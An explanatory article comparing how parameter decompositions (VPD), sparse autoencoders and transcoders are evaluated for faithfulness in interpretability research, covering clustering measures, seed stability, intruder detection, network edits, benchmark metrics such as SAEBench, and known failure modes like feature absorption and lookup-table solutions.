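In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, an informal experiment published by Goodfire, Mayner tested whether a different measure of similarity would group subcomponents better. He compared ten measures on 20 decompositions of toy networks whose correct groups were known. He had predicted that Fisher similarity, which compares how subcomponents affect the output, would do best, but it scored −0.01 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Grouping subcomponents by how their importances rise and fall together scored 0.99.

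The score also seemed to depend on the threshold for rounding importances to 0 or 1. Mayner got a score of 0.98 with a threshold of 0.1, but 0.76 with a threshold of 0.01, which is the default in the VPD team's clustering. The difference came from a small set of toy networks and was not statistically clear, but the higher threshold would be easy to try on the language model.

The near-perfect score is probably due partly to the task. In these toy networks, a function's subcomponents are all needed exactly when its input is present, so subcomponents that belong together are also important together. The networks also don't process token sequences, so they can't be used to test for mechanisms whose parts act at different positions, which the VPD team's procedure can miss.

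Mayner also compared the measures on the 67-million-parameter model, where nobody knows the correct groups. He used prompts that should continue with a closing bracket or a possessive pronoun. Removing the groups based on shared importance lowered the log-probability of the right token by 7 to 8 nats more than removing the groups from two rival measures, which corresponds to a probability 1,600 to 4,200 times lower. But it also harmed predictions on unrelated text more, so these groups may just contain more of the parts that the network needs for all text. A test of whether the groups captured interactions gave no result, because it required 256 matched pairs for each comparison and there were none.

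### Repeating the decomposition with new seeds

If a network has one correct decomposition and the method finds it, rerunning the method from a different random start should give the same parts. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with five seeds on the same network. For each part in one run, they found the most similar part in another and averaged the cosine similarities.

| What they compared | After training | Before training |
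|---|---|---|
| Read vectors | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Write vectors | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Whole subcomponents | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Groups of subcomponents | 0.32 | – |

The runs agree far more than random parts would, but a typical subcomponent has no close match in another run. The score is lowest for whole subcomponents because the cosine similarity between two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities between their read vectors and their write vectors. Two subcomponents with a similarity of 0.5 on both would score only 0.25. An average of 0.28 could also come from a minority of nearly identical subcomponents and a majority with no counterpart, in which case the minority would deserve much more trust.

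Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give these numbers. They suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions, just as a matrix that copies a plane does. But if the runs differed only in how they split the same mechanisms, the groups should match much better than the individual subcomponents, and they match only slightly better. The poorly tuned clustering may partly explain this. Comparing the spaces that sets of subcomponents span would avoid relying on the clustering.

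The training objective may be another cause. Transcoders trained to reproduce each layer's activations matched well between seeds, scoring 0.81 for the per-layer type and 0.61 for the cross-layer type. Training them on the network's final output instead, as is done for VPD, lowered the scores to 0.44 and 0.35. Matching only the final output probably leaves a decomposition more freedom to vary.

### Spotting the odd one out

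Intruder detection tests whether the texts that involve a part have something in common. The test gives a language model several examples in which the part is important and one in which it is not, and the model has to pick out the exception. Random guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time.

When Bushnaq and colleagues ignored importances below 0.1, VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer, and better than transcoders trained on the final output. Including the smaller importances made the subcomponents' scores much lower.

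The test can help expose mergers, because an intruder is harder to spot among examples from two unrelated circuits. But many wrong decompositions would also score well. A lookup table with one part per subject would do very well, since all the examples for a part would be about the same subject. The test also relies on the predictor's importances, so the query subcomponent for linking verbs could score well as a detector of "there is" even though it also responds to the verb in other phrases.

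Automated labels also require caution. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google language model, wrote them from up to 30 examples per subcomponent. Two query subcomponents respond mainly to the tokens just after the start of a text, but their labels apparently do not reflect this pattern, which depends on position rather than meaning.

### Editing the network

A correct description of a part should let someone change the network's behaviour by changing that part. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the 67-million-parameter model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". They chose a subcomponent in the layer 2 MLP that is important on the first character of emoticons but not on the same character elsewhere, and replaced its write vector with one that raises the score of "o".

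The edit worked, and the team compared it with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small low-rank correction to a weight matrix. The LoRA corrections learned to predict "o" in the right places while leaving the other predictions alone. With ten training examples, LoRA caused less disruption than the manual edit in the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon, but more in the rest of the dataset. With 947 examples, it caused less disruption in both places.

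The manual edit competed with LoRA without further training, which is impressive, but it is limited evidence for the decomposition. The team replaced the write vector, so the experiment tested only whether the read vector picks out emoticons. They also defined the target positions as those where the chosen subcomponent is important, which made the task fit the subcomponent. They describe the example as cherry-picked and the investigation as very preliminary.

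One of VPD's developers tried a more demanding edit in a 2026 hackathon project, an exploratory study carried out largely by AI agents. The edit was meant to destroy the same model's ability to predict German while preserving its English. The developer trained only one number, the strength of a subcomponent labelled as German. About four tokens of German text were enough to reduce German predictions to the level of random guessing with little damage to English. LoRA corrections to all 24 matrices needed 32 tokens. The developer called this cheating in a sense, because the decomposition had already used a great deal of German text.

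The effects on other languages were more informative. The training objective protected only English, and LoRA usually damaged French, Spanish and Italian as well. The single-number edit left French and Spanish almost unchanged but harmed Italian, and the subcomponent's examples suggested that the subcomponent was not purely German. An earlier version of the edit adjusted 16 subcomponents, most of them labelled as relating to foreign languages in general, and often harmed the other languages too. The labels therefore helped predict side effects that the developer had forgotten to guard against.

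The best version of the edit made the subcomponent's strength negative, so the subcomponent ran in reverse. A negative strength is outside the range of permitted masks, and it may have suppressed German instead of removing the mechanism that predicts it. Setting the strength to zero and measuring how much worse the German predictions get would test whether the subcomponent is necessary for German.

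## How these tests differ from those for sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Researchers use sparse autoencoders and transcoders far more often than parameter decompositions, and have debated how to test them for longer. The standard tests keep only the latents that are active on an input and measure how well the result matches the original network. These tests are therefore similar to selected-only reconstruction, the check that a lookup table can pass.

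### How researchers score a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector x from one point in a network and computes

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

where h holds the activations of the latents, nearly all of them zero, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each column of W_D is one direction from the dictionary, so x̂ is a weighted sum of the active latents' directions plus a constant vector. Training minimises

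‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|h₁| + |h₂| + …)

where a larger λ leads to fewer active latents. The TopK autoencoders of Gao and colleagues have no such penalty and simply keep the k largest latents.

Two of the usual measures come from these formulas. L0 is the average number of active latents per token. Explained variance is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the average squared error from always guessing the mean activation, so a perfect reconstruction scores 1 and the constant guess scores 0.

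The third measure uses the network's predictions, because even a small error in x̂ can do harm if it lies in a direction that later layers depend on. Researchers put x̂ in place of x, run the rest of the network and record the cross-entropy. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, define

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

where H_orig is the original cross-entropy, H* is the cross-entropy with the reconstruction in place, and H₀ is the cross-entropy with the activation set to zero. Suppose these are 3.0, 3.2 and 8.0. The score is (3.2 − 8.0) / (3.0 − 8.0) = 0.96, or 96 per cent. If the baseline were the mean activation instead of zero, and gave a cross-entropy of 5.0, the same autoencoder would score 90 per cent. A much worse autoencoder, with a cross-entropy of 4.0, would score 80 per cent on the first scale and 50 per cent on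 the second.

### Transcoders and error terms

A transcoder has the same form, but it takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used transcoders to trace circuits in GPT-2-small. Transcoders make circuits easier to trace because a latent's effect no longer has to pass through the MLP's neurons to reach the next layer.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, developed the cross-layer version. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, predict the output of the MLP in layer ℓ as

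ŷ_ℓ = W_{1→ℓ} a₁ + W_{2→ℓ} a₂ + … + W_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ

where a₁ holds the latents that read from layer 1, and W_{1→ℓ} holds the directions they write to layer ℓ. Putting these predictions in place of every MLP gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer language model, their largest replacement model agreed with the original about the most likely next token on half of the test prompts. They had kept only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, so easy predictions did not raise the score.

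To explain a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add an error term, e = y − ŷ, to each MLP's predicted output ŷ, where y is the actual output. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalization scaling factors at their original values. These changes guarantee that the final output matches the original exactly, just as the remainder does in a parameter decomposition, so the match gives no evidence about the parts.

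The error term is more permissive than the remainder, which is one fixed matrix that the ablation tests can remove. The error term takes a new value at every position of every prompt, and the local model always keeps it in full. Suppose part of a network computes the absolute value of x, but a faulty transcoder computes ReLU(x). At x = −2, the transcoder gives 0 instead of 2, so the error term adds 2. If x then changes to −3 with the error term fixed at 2, the original gives 3 but the corrected transcoder still gives 2.

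Ameisen and colleagues define mechanistic faithfulness by how similarly the two models respond to such changes. They pushed activations along the directions of particular latents and compared the effects with the predictions from their graphs. The effects generally matched the predictions qualitatively, with some deviations.

### Five structural differences

| | Sparse autoencoder | Transcoder | Parameter decomposition (VPD) |
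|---|---|---|---|
| Usual training target | Activations at one point | Output of each MLP | Final predictions |
| What the parts must sum to | Nothing fixed | Nothing fixed | The original weights |
| What runs in the test | The network with a reconstruction spliced in | The network with its MLPs replaced | The network with altered weights |
| Removing a part | Needs a baseline, usually zero | Needs a baseline, usually zero | Needs no substitute activation |
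| Unselected parts switched on | Not in the standard measures | Not in the standard measures | Yes, at random and by search |

The lack of a fixed sum matters most when a dictionary contains a part that the network does not. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders on a network that takes the absolute value of each number in a list. By default, the transcoders learned the right mechanism, with one latent for the positive side of each number and one for the negative side. When he made a single input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), account for about 5 per cent of the data, the transcoder developed a latent that responds specifically to p and outputs p, although the network processes p like any other input.

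The extra latent is useful because it lowers L0 on p from three active latents, which the faithful solution needs, to one. Suppose this latent outputs p times ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2). On p, it correctly outputs (1, 1, 1). On (1, 1, 0.5), it alone outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), whereas the network outputs (1, 1, 0.5).

This is the lookup table problem again, but harder to detect. A transcoder can work without a leftover part to cancel the invented one, so random masks have no canceling pair to separate. The latent for p is also inactive on other inputs, so the usual tests have nothing to restore on those inputs.

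Transcoders normally have to match the original activations after every MLP. Olah points out that this leaves limited room for a different mechanism. VPD lacks this safeguard because it matches only the final predictions.

The difference in baselines is also less clear-cut than it looks in the table. In SAEBench alone, Karvonen and colleagues set latents to zero in two tests, to negative values in a third, and to values from another prompt in a fourth. In a parameter decomposition, a subcomponent that writes nearly the same vector on every input acts like a constant, so deleting it has the same drawback as setting an activation to zero.

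### A worst-case test for a dictionary

VPD's mask search cannot be applied directly to a dictionary, because an inactive latent has an activation of zero and stays at zero under any mask. An unimportant subcomponent usually has a nonzero activation, so a mask can restore its effect.

TopK autoencoders offer one way round this. They calculate a value for every latent before discarding all but the k largest, so a search could restore any of the discarded values:

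x̂(m) = Σ_selected z_i d_i + Σ_others m_i z_i d_i + b_D

where z_i is the calculated value, d_i is the latent's direction, and the search may choose any m_i between 0 and 1. It would probably find damaging combinations easily. But this would not refute anything the autoencoder's users believe, because they do not normally suppose that the discarded values are harmless.

An explanation built from latents is a stronger claim, so it is a better target. Ameisen and colleagues prune their graphs to about a tenth of the nodes while keeping about 80 per cent of the behaviour the graph explains. A tester could keep the latents in the pruned graph fixed and search for the most damaging way to remove the other active latents and the error terms. A large effect would show that the pruned graph omits something important, such as the parts that suppressed rival words in the "her" example.

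A search could also vary the activations entering an MLP and look for the place where the transcoder is most wrong:

max ‖MLP(x + v) − T(x + v)‖ over all v no longer than ε

where T is the transcoder and ε limits the size of the change. This would catch the latent for p, whose output changes in the wrong way as the input moves away from p.

Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, is an average version of the same idea. The Jacobian J is the table of rates at which each output responds to each input. He penalises the average over random directions v of

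‖J_MLP v − J_T v‖²

which measures how differently the two respond to a small push. In the toy model, this penalty removed the memorised latent, though it left some of the others slightly rotated. Olah warns that a transcoder could cheat with latents that have large weights but are barely active, much as some image classifiers hid their weaknesses from gradient searches. He also expects superposition to blur the true Jacobian, so a perfect match may be undesirable. He presents all of this as preliminary, with low confidence.

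None of the eight SAEBench metrics is a worst-case test. The closest, RAVEL, optimises a mask over latents to find a change that makes a model's output place Paris in Japan, for example, while still giving French as the language spoken there. A worst-case search would look for changes that should have no effect but do.

### High scores without the right features

Several groups have shown that dictionaries can score well on the standard measures for reasons unrelated to the network's mechanisms. The clearest case uses artificial data whose true features are known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four types of autoencoder exactly 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, and counted a feature as found if some latent had a high cosine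 similarity with it.

When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK found 99.9 per cent of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real networks, all four types explained 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK found 43 per cent of the features and the others found only 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them the most common ones.

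For real activations, where the true features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions whose training was restricted. One version froze the dictionary directions at their random starting values, and another froze the encoder at its random starting values. A third let the directions change but required each to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. Most of the tests used Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model.

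| Measure | Handicapped | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability, judged by a language model | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts in single latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts (RAVEL) | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These results count against the measures, but the third handicap still allows a good deal of learning. Activations in this model have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. Under the rule, a direction that starts at right angles to a real feature can turn until its similarity with the feature is 0.6. The completely frozen versions are therefore better evidence that a high score needs little learning.

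Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the network instead of the dictionary. They took Pythia models, open research models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size. A language model described latents from autoencoders trained on the original and randomised networks, then used the descriptions to pick out the tokens on which the latents were active. For the larger Pythia models, it picked out these tokens about as accurately for random networks as for trained ones.

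The autoencoders may have found real structure in the random networks, because text has a sparse structure (most words are rare) and a random network may preserve much of it. Many of the latents in the random networks seemed to respond to only one or a few tokens. In the trained networks, latents became less tied to single tokens in later layers, but the interpretability score does not measure that difference. The result also does not test loss recovered, because Heap and colleagues note that this measure makes no sense for a network that predicts badly to begin with.

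A random network would be a useful control for parameter decompositions too. It still has outputs to match, so KL divergence remains meaningful, but it has no specialised mechanisms learned in training. If VPD described a random network with as few parts and as little error as a trained one, its scores would provide little evidence about learned mechanisms.

For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 sparse autoencoders of seven types and found that better scores on sparsity and reconstruction did not reliably lead to better results on other tasks. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn general and specific features together, were slightly worse at reconstruction but much better at keeping separate concepts in separate latents. For most other types, larger dictionaries improved loss recovered but worsened this separation.

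One cause is feature absorption. A latent for words starting with S may fire on 95 per cent of them but not on "snake", because the latent for "snake" already includes the information about its first letter. The autoencoder then needs one fewer active latent and reconstructs the input just as well, so absorption improves its score on the usual measures. Ablation tests should discourage absorption in a parameter decomposition. If the component for words starting with S were treated as unimportant on "snake" but still responded to it, random masks would turn the component partly back on, and the first-letter information would be added more than once.

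Cross-layer transcoders have another way to save. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, the work on shortened chains mentioned earlier, blames their training objective. The sparsity penalty in *Circuit Tracing* shows how this can happen. For each latent, it is proportional to

tanh(c ‖w‖ a)

where a is the latent's activation, w joins all its write vectors into one long vector, and c is a constant. Take c and a as 1 and write vectors of length 1. Two latents in different layers, each writing to one MLP output, cost 2 × tanh(1) = 1.52. A single early latent writing to both costs tanh(√2) = 0.89. The penalty therefore favours computing everything early, even if the network computes the second result from the first.

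### The comparison on the 67-million-parameter model

Bushnaq and colleagues tested transcoders and VPD on the same network. They replaced all four MLPs at once with per-layer transcoders, cross-layer transcoders or the selected VPD subcomponents, and measured the rise in cross-entropy. The transcoders averaged 8 to 64 active latents per layer.

A subcomponent and a latent are different kinds of object, so Bushnaq and colleagues counted active parts in three ways:

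- Parts per module. This is the number of active latents in each transcoder layer, or active subcomponents in each weight matrix.
- Parts per MLP output. VPD uses two matrices for each MLP, so both count. A cross-layer latent counts towards every later output it writes to.
- Active parameters. A per-layer latent reads 768 numbers and writes 768, which takes 1,536 parameters. A VPD subcomponent connects 768 numbers to 3,072 neurons, or the reverse, and takes 3,840. A cross-layer latent in the first layer also takes 3,840, because it has four write vectors.

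With the usual training objectives, VPD raised cross-entropy less for a given number of active parts, under all three ways of counting them. Its lead under the third is the most impressive because each of its parts has 2.5 times as many parameters as a per-layer latent.

This comparison favours VPD in several ways. VPD's training objective is based on the network's predictions, which the comparison also measures, whereas the transcoders were trained to match activations. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this is arguably unfair. The transcoders also trained on 500 million tokens, compared with about 13 billion positions for VPD, so training them for longer might narrow the gap. Finally, the counts of active parts leave out the mechanism that selects them. A transcoder selects its latents with one matrix multiplication and a cut-off, whereas VPD uses a predictor larger than the whole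 network.

### Training both on the final predictions

To remove the difference in objectives, Bushnaq and colleagues trained new transcoders on the KL divergence of the final predictions. When all the transcoders are in place, each can take as input either the altered activations, which include the errors of earlier transcoders, or the clean activations from a separate run of the original network. Researchers can also replace one MLP at a time. A perfect copy of each MLP would perform equally well in all three settings.

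The table gives the rise in cross-entropy for per-layer transcoders and for VPD.

| Method | Tested on altered activations | Tested on clean activations |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on altered activations | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Transcoders trained on clean activations | 2.9 to 3.5 | 0.18 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

VPD no longer leads overall here. The best transcoders do better in the setting they were trained for. With 16 active latents, the clean version raises the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. But the transcoders fail badly in the other setting. A loss increase of 3 cuts the geometric mean probability of the correct token to a twentieth of its original value. VPD's loss increase stays between 0.32 and 0.42 in all three settings, including the one with a single MLP replaced.

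Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors instead of copying each MLP. This is a good explanation of why changing the inputs degrades their performance so much, and it shows how a replacement can have a low error while working differently from the original. Stability is only a partial test of faithfulness, though, because a decomposition could be wrong in the same way in every setting.

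The failure also occurs mainly in transcoders trained in an unusual way. Those trained with only one MLP replaced at a time were the most robust, with a rise of 0.13 to 0.19 when one was in place and 0.56 to 0.99 when all four were. Ordinary transcoders are trained to match each MLP's activations separately, so they can't learn to correct one another's errors either.

VPD may be stable partly because its training is varied, masking a random selection of matrices at each position. Bushnaq and colleagues give this as one reason, along with VPD's use of the original architecture and weights. Training a transcoder on a random mixture of the three settings would help to separate the two explanations. If the transcoder became as stable as VPD, varied training would be enough to explain the stability, which would then not be evidence for decomposing weights rather than activations.

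### One layer of GPT-4

Bushnaq and colleagues also compare VPD with Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 autoencoder, which has 16 million latents. The autoencoder recovers 10 per cent of the training compute with one layer replaced, while VPD recovers 8 to 27 per cent with the whole of a small model decomposed. They describe the comparison as favourable to VPD.

The selected-only results, 8.0 to 11.8 per cent, are the closer comparison with the autoencoder's, and the values are about the same. The upper figure is not comparable because it comes from random masks, whereas an autoencoder's inactive latents are fully off.

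The autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. It therefore has to reproduce everything the earlier layers pass on, not just one layer's output. VPD alters more of the network but leaves the residual stream's direct connections intact.

The scale itself treats the two models differently. Suppose the part of the loss that more compute could still remove, R, falls in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the training compute. An intervention that raises the loss by δ then recovers a share of the compute equal to

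(R / (R + δ))^20

With δ = 0.1, this is 15 per cent if R is 1 but 2.6 per cent if R is 0.5. For a better-trained model, the same damage equates to losing a larger share of its compute, which would put the GPT-4 autoencoder at a disadvantage. Bushnaq and colleagues similarly caution that the comparison assumes both models used their compute about equally efficiently. These numbers can't be used to tell which method describes its network better.

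### The case for activation methods

Activation methods already work on much larger models. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 30 million features on the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Gao and colleagues applied an autoencoder to GPT-4. The most thorough tests of a parameter decomposition used a model with 67 million parameters. Someone studying a deployed model today would gain more from an imperfect activation method than from parameter decomposition, which nobody has applied to a whole model of that kind.

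Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are also easier to test than parameter decompositions. Karvonen and colleagues designed SAEBench to run all its evaluations within one to two hours for each autoencoder, and several need only stored activations instead of new runs of the network. Korznikov and colleagues could train each of their autoencoders in about 12 hours on one GPU, so it was practical to try many types, settings and controls.

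An autoencoder can also be held to a lower standard when researchers use it only to describe what activations contain. Olah argues that a dictionary used this way cannot mislead people much as long as its features are understandable and account for the activations. The danger is in using one to explain how the network computes. A search over all permitted masks would be an unnecessarily strict test of whether a model represents a concept at all.

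Dictionaries have a long list of known faults partly because they are a mature method. Many groups, including some with no stake in the methods, have trained them, shared them and looked for ways they fail. VPD's developers have released their code and reported VPD's failures under long searches, but far fewer outsiders have examined their decomposition, so its shorter list of known faults is not yet evidence that it has fewer faults.
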